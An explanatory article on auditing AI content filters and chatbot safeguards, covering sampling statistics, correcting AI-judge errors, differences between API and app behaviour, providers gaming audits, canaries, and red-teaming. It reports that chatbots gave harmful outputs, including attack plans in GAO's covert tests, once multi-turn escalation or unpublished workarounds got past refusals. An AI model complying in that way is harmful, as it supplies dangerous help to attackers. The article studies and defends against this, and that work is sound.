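Grok returned a message calling the request inappropriate for only seven of the 24 prompts that didn't produce the requested images. For others, it gave no response or a generic error, or produced pictures of different people. Excluding the 17 results without such a message would raise Grok's compliance over both rounds from 74 of 98 prompts (76%) to 74 of 81 (91%).

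The counts do show that X had not stopped Grok from making these images in private chats, because even the lower end of the second interval is above 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 82% to 67%, Reuters would have needed about 130 independent prompts in each round. Rare failures require many more prompts. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with the same reliability takes 4,670 prompts for each version of a model.

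### Estimating recall on real traffic

Planted items show how a filter handles the tester's material. To find out what share of real violations it catches, someone has to look for violations among the posts it let through.

Suppose a filter checks 1,000,000 posts and flags 10,000, of which 8,000 break the rules. Reviewers draw a random 5,000 of the 990,000 posts that passed and find 10 violations, a rate of 0.2%. At that rate, the filter missed an estimated 1,980 violations among all the posts that passed. Estimated recall is 8,000 / (8,000 + 1,980), or about 80%.

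The uncertainty comes mainly from those 10 violations. The exact interval for 10 in 5,000 is about 0.10% to 0.37%, which means 950 to 3,640 missed posts and a recall of roughly 69% to 89%. If the reviewers had read only 500 posts and found one violation, the estimated recall would still be 80%, but the interval would be 42% to 99%. In practice they would also have to estimate the 8,000 from a sample of the flagged posts, which is much easier because most flagged posts in this example are violations.

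Stratified sampling lets reviewers label fewer posts for the same precision. A separate model scores the posts the filter passed for risk, and reviewers divide those posts into bins by score, label a random sample from each bin and weight each bin's violation rate by its share of the posts. If the riskiest tenth of the passed posts contained 90% of the missed violations, labelling 2,500 posts from that tenth and 2,500 from the rest would be as precise as labelling about 14,000 chosen at random. A bad scoring model makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people still decide what counts as a violation and every post has a known chance of selection.

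The sample size matters as much as the estimate, but platforms don't always publish it. EU rules require the auditors of large platforms to justify their sample sizes and methods. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger et al., 2025) compares the platforms' first risk assessments. Snapchat stated a margin of error of ±5%, while YouTube referred to "statistically significant samples" without giving their size. Snapchat's margin could mean five percentage points, which would be far too wide for a violation found in 0.2% of posts, or 5% of the estimate, which would require labelling about 770,000 posts by simple random sampling.

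### Recall on Reddit

*Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) tested whether outsiders could estimate recall on a real platform. The Act asked platforms for "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. It did not say which measure to use, whether to judge posts by the law or by the platform's own rules, or whether to count all visible posts or only those users reported. A platform could therefore choose the combination that made it look best.

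In a small experiment, Wei and colleagues built a crude filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords. On the Civil Comments dataset, it was nearly 95% accurate but caught only about a third of the toxic comments. They argue that "accuracy" should mean precision and recall, since a false alarm interferes with free expression and a miss leaves people exposed to illegal or discriminatory content. The EU now asks for both alongside accuracy in its standard template, but YouTube's two very different recall figures suggest that platforms still have some freedom to decide what to count.

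For the Reddit study, the researchers chose personal attacks as the violation. They collected up to 100,000 comments from each of six subreddits (topic-based forums) in December 2022. A classifier sorted the visible comments into eight equal bins by how likely they were to be attacks, and the researchers labelled 50 from each bin.

| Subreddit | Visible comments that were attacks | Comments removed | Recall if every removal was an attack |
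|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 0.77% | 9.9% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 12.9% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15.0% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 0.89% | 18.2% |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 2.06% | 40.7% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7.65% | 83.6% |

The last column is an upper limit because the researchers couldn't read the removed comments and counted every removal as a correctly identified attack. This may make r/legaladvice look much better than it is, since its moderators also remove many off-topic comments. If only one in ten of its removals were attacks, recall would be about 34%. The low figures are more informative because even if every removal was an attack, moderators in r/politics removed at most about a tenth of the personal attacks.

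The published intervals appear too narrow. For r/politics, the study gives a recall of 9.2% to 10.7%, based on 400 labelled comments. But it also calculates that estimating the rate of attacks there to within 20% would take 1,033 labels, and the published interval for that rate is within about 8%. An interval consistent with that calculation would put recall at roughly 8% to 14%, which is still very low, so the main finding about r/politics still holds.

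The figures also combine removals by software and by human moderators, so they don't measure Reddit's automated filters, which the law covers. Outsiders would need records of who or what removed each comment and a sample of the removed text. Wei and colleagues nonetheless found that stratified sampling would require 15% to 42% less labelling than random sampling, and concluded that Reddit could feasibly report recall every year.

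### Correcting for mistakes in the labels

The calculations so far treat the labels as correct, but both people and AI systems make mistakes when they label. Pinterest's correction for such mistakes, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, can also be written in terms of the labeller's sensitivity (the share of true violations it recognises) and specificity (the share of acceptable items it correctly clears):

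true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides realistic error rates for an AI judge, a language model that labels text in place of a person. The paper compared GPT-5.4's verdicts with known labels on 164 pairs of items. The model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1% sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (96.8% specificity). Suppose a judge with the same error rates reads a chatbot's replies to 2,000 forbidden requests and marks 200 of them (10%) as harmful. Correcting for the judge's errors gives a rate of (0.100 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1), or about 8.1%.

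If the judge marked only 2% of replies as harmful, the formula would give an impossible negative rate. A judge that wrongly flags about 3% of harmless replies would, on average, flag more than 2% even if the chatbot never gave a harmful answer. To measure a low miss rate, a tester needs a judge with an even lower false-positive rate, or people to check everything the judge flags.

The error rates are themselves estimates from a small sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. The variance of the corrected rate *θ* is approximately

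[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

where *p* is the observed rate among *n* replies, *q*₀ is the specificity measured on *m*₀ harmless examples, and *q*₁ is the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ harmful ones. With their adjustments for small samples, the interval around 8.1% runs from about 2% to 12%. Most of that width comes from having only 94 examples with which to measure specificity. Having the judge read another 10,000 replies would barely narrow the interval, whereas having people label a few hundred more harmless examples would help a great deal.

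The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the test as on the examples used to measure its errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where this assumption reversed the result. Two AI judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, the denominator of the correction (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies any error about elevenfold. In one comparison, using a single set of error rates for both models gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. These judges were marking factual answers, but the same could happen when a tester compares two chatbots that phrase harmful answers differently. The tester should check the judge against human labels for each chatbot separately.

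An AI judge's results are most misleading when it reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored transaction agents in live use and had a recall of about 0.2, measured over failure patterns. In its main batch, the judge reported a failure rate of 0%. Without human labels, that figure puts no limit on the true rate, because a judge that never flags anything would report the same. If human labels showed that a judge catches one in five harmful answers, 299 clean verdicts would support an upper limit of about 5% on the true failure rate instead of 1%.

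### When nobody may read the traffic

All these methods need someone to read a sample of real messages, and some business customers of AI services have contracts that forbid it. In *CorrectGuard* (October 2026), Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman looked for a way to evaluate a filter under this restriction. All three work at Microsoft, which sells such services.

CorrectGuard uses a separate model that receives a message and the filter's decision and predicts whether the decision was correct. The model is trained on public datasets, so nobody needs to read private messages. To imitate unfamiliar traffic, the researchers used 13 datasets of harmful requests, attacks and ordinary questions, and tested the model on each one after training it only on the others. They tried this with three openly available filters whose average accuracy ranged from 58% to 69%.

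The baseline was to assume that every filter decision was correct, so its accuracy equalled the filter's. The best predictor was GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples. For the weakest filter, Granite Guardian, it raised the share of correct judgements from 58% to 84%, a gain of about 25 percentage points. For the other two filters, the largest gains were 11 and 14 points.

The gains didn't transfer reliably to new data. With one filter, Qwen3Guard, the GPT-5.4 predictors beat the baseline on only six to eight of the 13 datasets, depending on how the researchers chose the instructions and examples. A smaller model trained specifically for the task did worse than the baseline on average for two of the three filters. The researchers also tested a stricter setup that hid the messages even from the predictor, giving it only scrambled numerical fingerprints of them. The average change ranged from a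 half-point loss to a three-point gain.

The predictors that produced probabilities were also poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities didn't match how often the filter was right. Even in the best case, the average gap was about 20 percentage points. An auditor who averaged these probabilities to estimate a filter's accuracy could therefore be badly wrong, and Faulkner and colleagues say that CorrectGuard doesn't necessarily estimate overall accuracy well.

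The predictor is better at ranking decisions by how likely they are to be wrong. For each filter, the best ranking identified a group of 24% to 36% of decisions in which at most 10% were errors. The error rates over all decisions were 33% to 44%. If some customers agreed to let an auditor read their messages, the auditor could use these rankings to divide decisions into bins for a stratified sample. The predictor's mistakes would make the sampling less efficient without biasing the estimate, but the estimate would cover only the customers who had agreed.

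## Whether the tester meets the same filter as the users

The filter that handles a tester's items may differ from the one that handles ordinary traffic, so a tester can measure a miss rate precisely and still learn little about what users experience. The difference is often unintentional, as when a provider runs one model in its app and another in the service it sells to developers, or updates a classifier the week after a test. A provider can also recognise the tester and give special answers, which is much harder to detect.

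### The developer interface and the consumer app

Many researchers test chatbots through the API, where software can send thousands of prompts cheaply, although most people use the app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the two for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They sent each prompt to the app and the API within seconds, so that an update was unlikely to explain any difference, and turned off memory and personalisation. On nine standard tests of ability, factual knowledge, social bias and sycophancy (siding with the user regardless of merit), the models scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The API results were also slightly more consistent when the researchers repeated a question.

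These tests show why an API result is a poor substitute for an app result, though they didn't measure content filters. The gap between API and app scores varied greatly, reaching 28 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on sycophancy, and it sometimes reversed the order of two models. On the bias test, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%).

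The researchers also couldn't make the API behave like the app by changing its settings. Adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' hidden instructions reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Adjusting the randomness of the replies or the amount of reasoning didn't reliably close it either. Part of the gap may exist because the app and the API use different versions of a model under the same name, which outsiders can't check.

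A tester who builds a copy of a product has a similar problem. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) gives the example of Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot that passes sums to a calculator. A copy without the calculator would make arithmetic errors that pupils don't see.

### Two comparisons on sensitive and harmful requests

In October 2025, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (*Dual Standards*, 2026) put 100 prompts about religion, politics, sexuality, hate and other contentious subjects to Gemini and ChatGPT, through both the API and the website. Some were ordinary questions, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square, and others asked for help with violence. Two of the researchers and two language models then judged which reply in each pair was more "moderated", which could mean a refusal, a warning or an evasive answer. The table gives the number of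 pairs out of 100 in which one route was stricter.

| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently more restrictive. In every row, the website was judged stricter more often than the API, but the human annotators found so few differences that chance could easily explain their results. Even for GPT-4o's split of 18 to 9 on Gemini, a result at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time if neither route were stricter. Claude's figures are far too lopsided for chance, but its labels matched the human annotators' on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs, so it probably used a different standard for moderation. A separate classifier, which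 labelled each reply on its own, found more moderation in Gemini's API replies (89%) than in its website replies (78%).

The Canadian audit by Steel and colleagues measured something closer to a miss rate. They chose ten harmful objectives, such as getting instructions for an explosive or messages to bully a particular child. For each objective, an attacking language model began with a harmless question and escalated over up to 20 turns. Another model scored each reply for refusal and for how convincing and specific it was. A run succeeded if the chatbot gave a convincing and specific answer. They tried each objective three times in each of two languages, for a total of 60 runs per system.

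| Product | Harmful response through the API | Harmful response in the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | not available | 5% |

The rates range from 1 run in 60 for Claude's API to two-thirds for Gemini's app. Only ChatGPT was clearly more resistant in its app, but the app mostly served a different model. The comparison is cleaner for Claude because its app and API both used Haiku 4.5, but the difference between one success and four could easily be due to chance. Gemini's app showed no sign of extra protection, although it too sometimes served a lighter model.

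The two studies may have reached different results because they measured different behaviour. A website can add more warnings to a single reply and still comply when a user persists. In three of the Canadian self-harm runs, the chatbot offered a crisis resource and also produced the harmful content, so the same conversation could count as moderated in one study and as a failure in the other. The studies also tested different models, seven or eight months apart. Steel and colleagues reached the APIs through OpenRouter, a broker that passes requests to providers, so its routing may have affected their API results.

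Meta AI's low rate of 5% has another explanation. Its app stopped 87% of the runs outright, often at the harmless opening question, and then locked the account for 24 hours. The audit did not score over-blocking, so we can't tell from that rate whether Meta's filter recognises harmful requests well or just blocks a lot.

### Accounts and regions

Two people using the same app may also meet different filters. Steel and colleagues used fresh accounts, which kept old conversations from influencing the results but made the tester unlike a regular user. OpenAI's age prediction, for example, uses the age of the account, the times of day its owner is active and patterns of use. A new test account has little of this history, so ChatGPT may apply its protections for teenagers differently to a tester than to a 15-year-old who has used it for a year.

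The tester's location also matters. Meta AI gives European accounts more restricted memory and personalisation than American or Canadian ones. Anthropic proactively enforces its minimum age only in certain US states, where it can rely on app-store laws. A test in one country is therefore weak evidence about a product in another, even if it has the same name in both.

Testing can also change how the provider treats the account. Providers may apply stricter limits to users they have flagged, and a tester who sends hundreds of harmful requests is likely to be flagged. The tester would then measure a stricter filter than a first-time attacker would face. The tester can check for this by sending the same small set of requests when the account is new and again at the end of testing. If the filter blocks more of them the second time, while a new account still gets the original result, the account's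 history is probably affecting the test.

### Detecting a silent change

Providers often update chatbots without announcing it, so even a test of a named model is aimed at what *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) calls "a moving target". Steel and colleagues were able to measure the effect of a model change because Google released a new Gemini model during their audit. They repeated all 60 API runs with the same objectives, attacker and judge.

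| Objective | Older model: successful attacks | Newer model: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Bullying a child | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Terrorism, in English | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Making intimate images without consent | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| All objectives | 58% | 62% |

The overall rate barely changed, but resistance to self-harm requests improved and resistance to bullying requests fell sharply. The new model also resisted attacks better in French and worse in English. These groups are small, and all six bullying runs pursued the same objective, so the results don't establish how Gemini handles bullying in general. Even so, they show that a nearly unchanged overall rate can hide large changes in what gets through.

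Repeating a fixed set of items also makes smaller changes easier to detect, because the tester can compare the two verdicts on each item. Suppose a filter misses 30 of 300 harmful items in May and 42 in June. If the two months used separate samples, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 13% of the time. But if the items are the same, the tester might find that 15 went from blocked to passed and only 3 from passed to blocked. Chance alone would tend to split those 18 switches about evenly, and would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time.

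Verdicts sometimes change without any update to the filter. In the Canadian audit, repeated attacks on the same objective produced both a success and a failure in 27% of the combinations of product, route, language and objective, partly because the attacker wrote new prompts each time. A tester should therefore run the fixed set several times in the first week to learn how much the verdicts vary when nothing has changed. Filters that return a score are easier to monitor. If a classifier normally gives the same text the same score, a different score reveals an update even when the verdict stays the same. Repetition need not be expensive. The Canadian team spent about $42 on API fees, though it ran the attacking model on its own hardware.

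A tester can also use statistics to detect a change in the wording of a chatbot's replies. The tester collects replies to the same prompts from two sources, measures how much the two collections differ, and then repeats the measurement many times with all the replies shuffled into two random groups. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the sources probably aren't serving the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used this kind of test on companies that host Meta's Llama models. Because these models are openly available, they could run their own copies as a trustworthy reference. Of the 31 services they tested, 11 produced detectably different output.

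Closed models have no such public reference, so a tester can only compare today's replies with earlier ones or one route with another. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, also found that tests based only on text work poorly when the substitute is very similar to the original or the provider uses it for only some requests. A provider could also change the model without changing the filter's classifiers, or the reverse, so a filter tester still needs to compare decisions on known items.

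Reusing the same 300 items every month also brings back the problem of contamination, because a provider that sees them can correct the filter's errors on those items alone. If the tester adds new items of similar difficulty to each round, it can check whether the filter does better only on the old ones.

### Meta and the searches that regulators ran

Meta's handling of scam adverts in Japan shows that a provider can influence the test itself. A December 2025 Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management, drew on internal company documents. In 2024, Japanese regulators were unhappy about fraudulent investment adverts and fake celebrity endorsements on Facebook and Instagram. They used Meta's Ad Library, a public database searchable by keyword, to check the company's progress.

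Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan most often used to find scam adverts in Meta's ad library, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent. The documents describe the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Eventually, staff went days without finding a scam through those searches. A prominent legislator said fraudulent adverts were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule.

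Meta then applied the method elsewhere, compiling lists of keywords for each country to imitate regulators' searches. It also changed the library so that a search triggered another check of the adverts it returned. An advert that the filter had missed was therefore checked again when somebody's search found it, but not when it appeared in a user's feed.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that removing scam adverts from the library was not misleading, because doing so also removed them from Meta's platforms. He said that staff regularly check the library for scams and that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

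Deleting scam adverts protects people, as Stone says, but targeting the ones that regulators' usual searches find makes those searches a misleading measure of the whole platform. Suppose 10,000 scam adverts are running and the searches would find 1,000 of them. If staff delete 990 of those, the regulators see a 99% fall, while the platform has 9.9% fewer scams. The fall in users' reports might be better evidence of a wider improvement, but the figure comes from Meta, and people can report less for reasons unrelated to the number of scams.

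Meta needed to know only which searches were popular, not which users were regulators. The method would be much less effective against testers who used keywords nobody had used before, or who collected adverts from volunteers' feeds.

### When the provider runs the audit interface

Regulators and researchers often get their data through an interface that the provider builds for them. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that this can't be their only source if the provider is willing to cheat. The provider knows that every query on the interface comes from an auditor and what the auditor is measuring. It can work out answers that would pass and return those, while its real system goes on treating users as before. The auditor receives exactly what an honest provider with a good system would have sent. More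 queries don't help because the provider can prepare those answers in the same way.

The paper concerns fairness audits, which check whether a system gives favourable decisions to different groups at similar rates. Its proof also applies to content filters. If a tester submits 1,000 harmful items through the audit interface, the provider can send them to a slower, better model or to human reviewers, and block them all. It can identify harmless test items the same way and let them through, so the over-blocking rate will look excellent too.

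One defence against cheating in fairness audits doesn't work when testing a filter's miss rate. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, propose that the auditor keep a private set of cases with known correct answers. To make an unfair system look fair, a provider may have to give some wrong answers, and the private set can expose them. The set must stay private because a provider that knew it could find answers that passed both the fairness test and the check against the set. In a miss-rate test, however, the provider cheats by correctly blocking harmful items that its live filter would have let through, so checking its answers against the right labels will only make it look better. The auditor needs to know how the live filter treats the items, whether or not that treatment is correct.

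An auditor who doesn't know whether users meet the same filter can't make up for it by choosing queries cleverly. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a provider that answers honestly during the audit and then switches to another model, which must give the same answers as before to every query the auditor asked. The paper proves that if the provider's model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no strategy for choosing queries protects the auditor better than random sampling. In that case, the answers to one set of queries place no limit on how the new model treats anything else. Repeating the old queries after the audit wouldn't reveal the switch, but sending new ones might.

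### Checking against a second source

The remedy that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose is to compare the audit interface with a second source, meaning evidence of the system's behaviour that the provider does not control. For most services, the obvious choice is the ordinary app or website. The audit has six steps:

1. The provider sets up the audit interface.
2. The auditor sends its queries.
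3. The provider answers them, either with its real system or with a doctored one.
4. The auditor records the answers.
5. The auditor collects results from the second source, matches them to the corresponding audit answers and counts the mismatches.
6. The auditor gives two verdicts, one on whether the answers meet the standard and one on whether they match what users get.

The two verdicts should be kept separate because a provider can fail one test and pass the other. Testers may get the same poor filter as users, or the audit interface may differ from the live filter even though the live filter would have passed.

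The sources don't have to match perfectly, as long as the auditor knows how often they would differ for an honest provider. In the paper's experiment, a simple model used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. It predicted high incomes for women at 24% of the rate for men, while the audit required at least 80%. A simulated audit interface hid this by changing low-income predictions for women to high-income ones. When it changed 32% of those low-income predictions, an auditor who used only that interface concluded that the model was fair.

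The second source gave first names but not gender, so the auditor guessed the gender from the name and was right 94.2% of the time. With 127 cross-checks, the auditor's wrong guesses would produce about 7 mismatches even if the provider were honest, and 13 or more in only about 3% of audits. The auditor can therefore treat 13 or more mismatches as a sign of manipulation. With 127 cross-checks out of 750 total queries, the method detected the manipulation 70% of the time, and with around 340 it always did. If the provider had altered 32% of all its answers, the paper's formula would give almost certain detection with 127 cross-checks. The simulated provider altered only negative predictions for women, which may be why the detection rate was only 70%.

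All of this took place on a simulated platform with an income model, so the 70% doesn't apply to content filters. The arithmetic still applies, and matching is easier because the tester can send exactly the same item through the audit interface and an ordinary account. Suppose a live filter misses 10% of harmful items but the audit interface shows 2%, because the provider has changed the answers on 8% of them. The tester resends 100 of the harmful audit items from an ordinary account. If the filter always treats the same item alike, there should be about 8 mismatches, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 4,000.

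If identical requests get different verdicts 5% of the time for innocent reasons, a dishonest provider is harder to detect. An honest provider would produce about 5 mismatches in 100 cross-checks and would reach the threshold of 10 less than 3% of the time. The dishonest one would produce about 12 and would reach the threshold in about 79% of audits. Doubling the cross-checks to 200, with the threshold at 16, raises the chance of detection to about 98%. The direction of the mismatches also helps distinguish the two. Random mismatches should go both ways about equally, but a provider that hides misses creates items that the audit interface blocks and the live filter passes.

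The auditor has to measure that 5% independently. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that a provider that supplies the expected mismatch rate can set it high enough to hide its manipulation. If the provider in this example persuaded the auditor that 12% of verdicts vary by chance, its 12 mismatches would look normal.

A mismatch does not prove bad intent. Data from TikTok's official interface differed significantly from its public site during the 2024 European elections, and poor engineering can cause such differences. Chatbot apps and APIs also differ for the many ordinary reasons that Wang and colleagues tried to control for. A regulator can avoid arguing about motives by requiring the provider to state that the audit interface runs the same filter, at the same thresholds, as the public product. Repeated mismatches beyond normal variation would then show that the statement is wrong, whatever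 their cause.

The method also fails if the provider recognises the second source. An auditor who sends the cross-checks from a government network or a day-old account may receive doctored answers to those as well. The cross-checks have to resemble ordinary use, as in the covert tests that some public bodies run.

### Canaries

An auditor who can't compare large numbers of items may still know independently how the real system treats a few. The auditor can hide queries about these items, called canaries, among the rest of the audit. If the provider changes the answer to one, the auditor knows that the provider has tampered with the results.

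Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the chance of detection as

P = 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*

where *n* is the number of audit queries, *m* is the number of answers the provider changes, *k* is the number of canaries, and *q* is the probability that the provider can't tell a canary from any other query. Each canary has a chance of *qm*/*n* of being among the changed answers, and the formula gives the chance that this happens to at least one. With 400 queries, 20 canaries and a provider that can't recognise any of them (*q* = 1), the results are:

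| Answers changed | Share of the audit | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% |
| 40 | 10% | 88% |

Canaries catch extensive tampering well but are poor at catching small adjustments, which can be enough to pass an audit. In a fairness audit with 200 people in each of two groups, changing two answers closes a gap of one percentage point. For a 95% chance of catching those two changes, the auditor would need to know the answers to 311 of the 400 queries in advance. Canaries are also less effective if the provider can recognise them. If it can spot one in five (*q* = 0.8), the chance of catching 40 changes falls from 88% to 81%.

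In a test of miss rates, the choice of canaries matters more than their number. Suppose the live filter would miss 40 of the 400 harmful items, and the provider changes 32 of those misses to blocks so that its miss rate looks like 2% instead of 10%. An item that the live filter already blocks can't reveal the tampering, because the provider has no reason to change its result. Twenty canaries chosen at random would detect the tampering 81% of the time. Three canaries chosen from items that the live filter is known to miss would detect it more than 99% of the time, because each has a 32 in 40 chance of being changed.

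The tester can find canaries, items that the live filter misses, by sending material through ordinary accounts before the audit. The provider might fix one of these misses before the audit, which would look like tampering. To rule this out, the tester can send the canaries through an ordinary account again straight after the audit. If the live filter still misses them and the audit interface blocks them, an update can't explain the difference. Where verdicts vary by chance, a different verdict on one canary isn't enough evidence, so the tester should send each item several times through both the ordinary account and the audit interface.

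### Hiding the audit set

In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues proposed a way to stop the provider from learning which answers the auditor will check. The auditor and the provider first agree on a large set of candidate items, for example 2,000. The provider runs its system on all of them, stores the answers in a database and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code that commits it to those answers. The auditor then secretly picks 400 of the items at random and retrieves only their answers.

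The auditor looks up answers using private information retrieval. For each lookup, it sends an encrypted list with a one at the position of the answer it wants and zeros everywhere else. Without decrypting the list, the provider multiplies each answer in its database by the matching entry, adds the products, and returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can read. The zeros cancel every other answer, so the auditor learns the one it asked for and the provider doesn't learn which one that was. The digest lets the auditor check that the provider hasn't swapped the database after committing to it.

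A provider that wants to cheat now has to improve its answers across the whole candidate set. In a test with COMPAS, a dataset about US criminal defendants, a provider trying to hide half of a racial gap had to change 39 of 1,389 answers when it knew the audit set, and 156 of 2,778 when it knew only the candidate set. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90%.

The chance of detection depends on the share of answers changed, not the number. The share doubled from 2.8% to 5.6% because the provider couldn't know which items the auditor would draw, so it had to remove more of the gap than the test required to be fairly sure of passing. In another test, on the HateDay tweets, the gap between languages was so small that the provider needed to change only 26 of 36,450 answers. Fifty canaries had a less than 3% chance of catching it.

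The cryptography takes little computing time. One retrieval takes about 28 milliseconds from a database of 128 mebibytes (about 134 million bytes) and 3.6 seconds from one of 8 gibibytes, not counting the preparation beforehand. For many filters, running the system on every candidate adds more computing time than the cryptography does. In the example, that means running it on 2,000 items instead of 400. The provider also has to agree on the candidate set, run the protocol and commit to its answers, so the method suits a regulator that can demand cooperation, but a journalist or an independent researcher can't use it alone.

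A provider can also easily cheat this protocol when the system is a content filter, because it sees all 2,000 candidates and can run them all through a better filter before committing to its answers. Filtering 2,000 items this way costs more than filtering 400, but a large company could easily afford it. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the selection doesn't stop a provider from altering answers across the whole candidate set. They suggest that a stronger protocol could have the system process encrypted inputs, so that the provider never sees the items, but this is still slow and often requires changes to the model. Secure hardware could also attest which filter ran. Without either, an auditor still needs canaries that the live filter is known to miss, or many cross-checks from ordinary accounts.

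Spreading the queries among many organisations can make them harder to recognise, but the provider may secretly control some of the organisations. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 honest auditors who pooled their totals without sharing their queries. Two more participants working for the provider could make an unfair model appear fair by submitting invented totals. Comparing auditors with one another is a less reliable way to catch this than checking each auditor against its own record, because an honest group that tests an unusual population can look like an outlier. The researchers' defence therefore collects results over many rounds and gives less weight to auditors whose figures are inconsistent with their earlier ones. With this defence, moderately or very unfair models never passed, even when 49% of the auditors were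 dishonest, but small degrees of unfairness remained hard to detect.

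## Adversarial testing by outsiders

A fixed test set measures how a filter handles requests written in advance, but a determined attacker reads each refusal and tries something else. In red-teaming, testers try to get past the safeguards as such an attacker would, and they record how much time, skill and money they needed.

The two methods can give opposite results on the same product. CCDH found that simple workarounds raised the share of ChatGPT's responses that were harmful from 41% to 82%. The US government found an even sharper contrast when it covertly tested four chatbots in spring 2026.

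### The GAO's covert tests

Senator Maggie Hassan asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO published its findings in November as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO used usage statistics to pick the four most used platforms as of April 2026, then randomly assigned two to a scenario about an explosive device and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. It also randomly labelled the platforms A to D, and the public version of the report doesn't link the letters to the companies. Readers therefore can't use the results to rank the four platforms or tell how any of them would have handled the other scenario.

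*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the method in more detail. The investigators used individual subscriber accounts and posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They decided in advance to end each test when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. They began with prewritten prompts from the US standards agency NIST, the non-profit MITRE and academic studies. None of these worked on any of the four platforms, so a tester who used only these prompts would have given every chatbot a perfect score.

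The investigators then adapted their approach to each platform's answers. According to GAO, their prompts triggered safeguards in every case, including refusing requests, removing information and suspending accounts. The investigators got around the safeguards with common techniques, which GAO did not publish, and obtained an attack plan from each platform in under 12 hours.

Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account only after testing had ended, and that two others deleted parts of the chat history the following day. GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. A late suspension might still stop an attacker who needs weeks of help, but these investigators already had what they wanted when the account was suspended.

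GAO checked whether the plans were feasible, since a frightening answer may be useless in practice. Its investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, located suggested materials and visited suggested sites. They built nothing and could not verify every step. GAO used "viable" to mean that a person could probably carry out a plan made with the information, which is a lower standard than showing that the attack would succeed. The site visits also revealed mistakes. Mascaro (2026) reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that one plan had roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls.

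*AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (ABC News, 2026) reports that all four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. None offered a detailed rebuttal. Anthropic said it took the finding seriously but could not verify it. Google said the tests used earlier models, OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond, and SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release.

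Anthropic's complaint illustrates a real drawback of secrecy. GAO withheld specific results and model information to prevent misuse, so independent readers can't check how it judged the answers. GAO did share its findings with the companies on request.

### What a success or a failure proves

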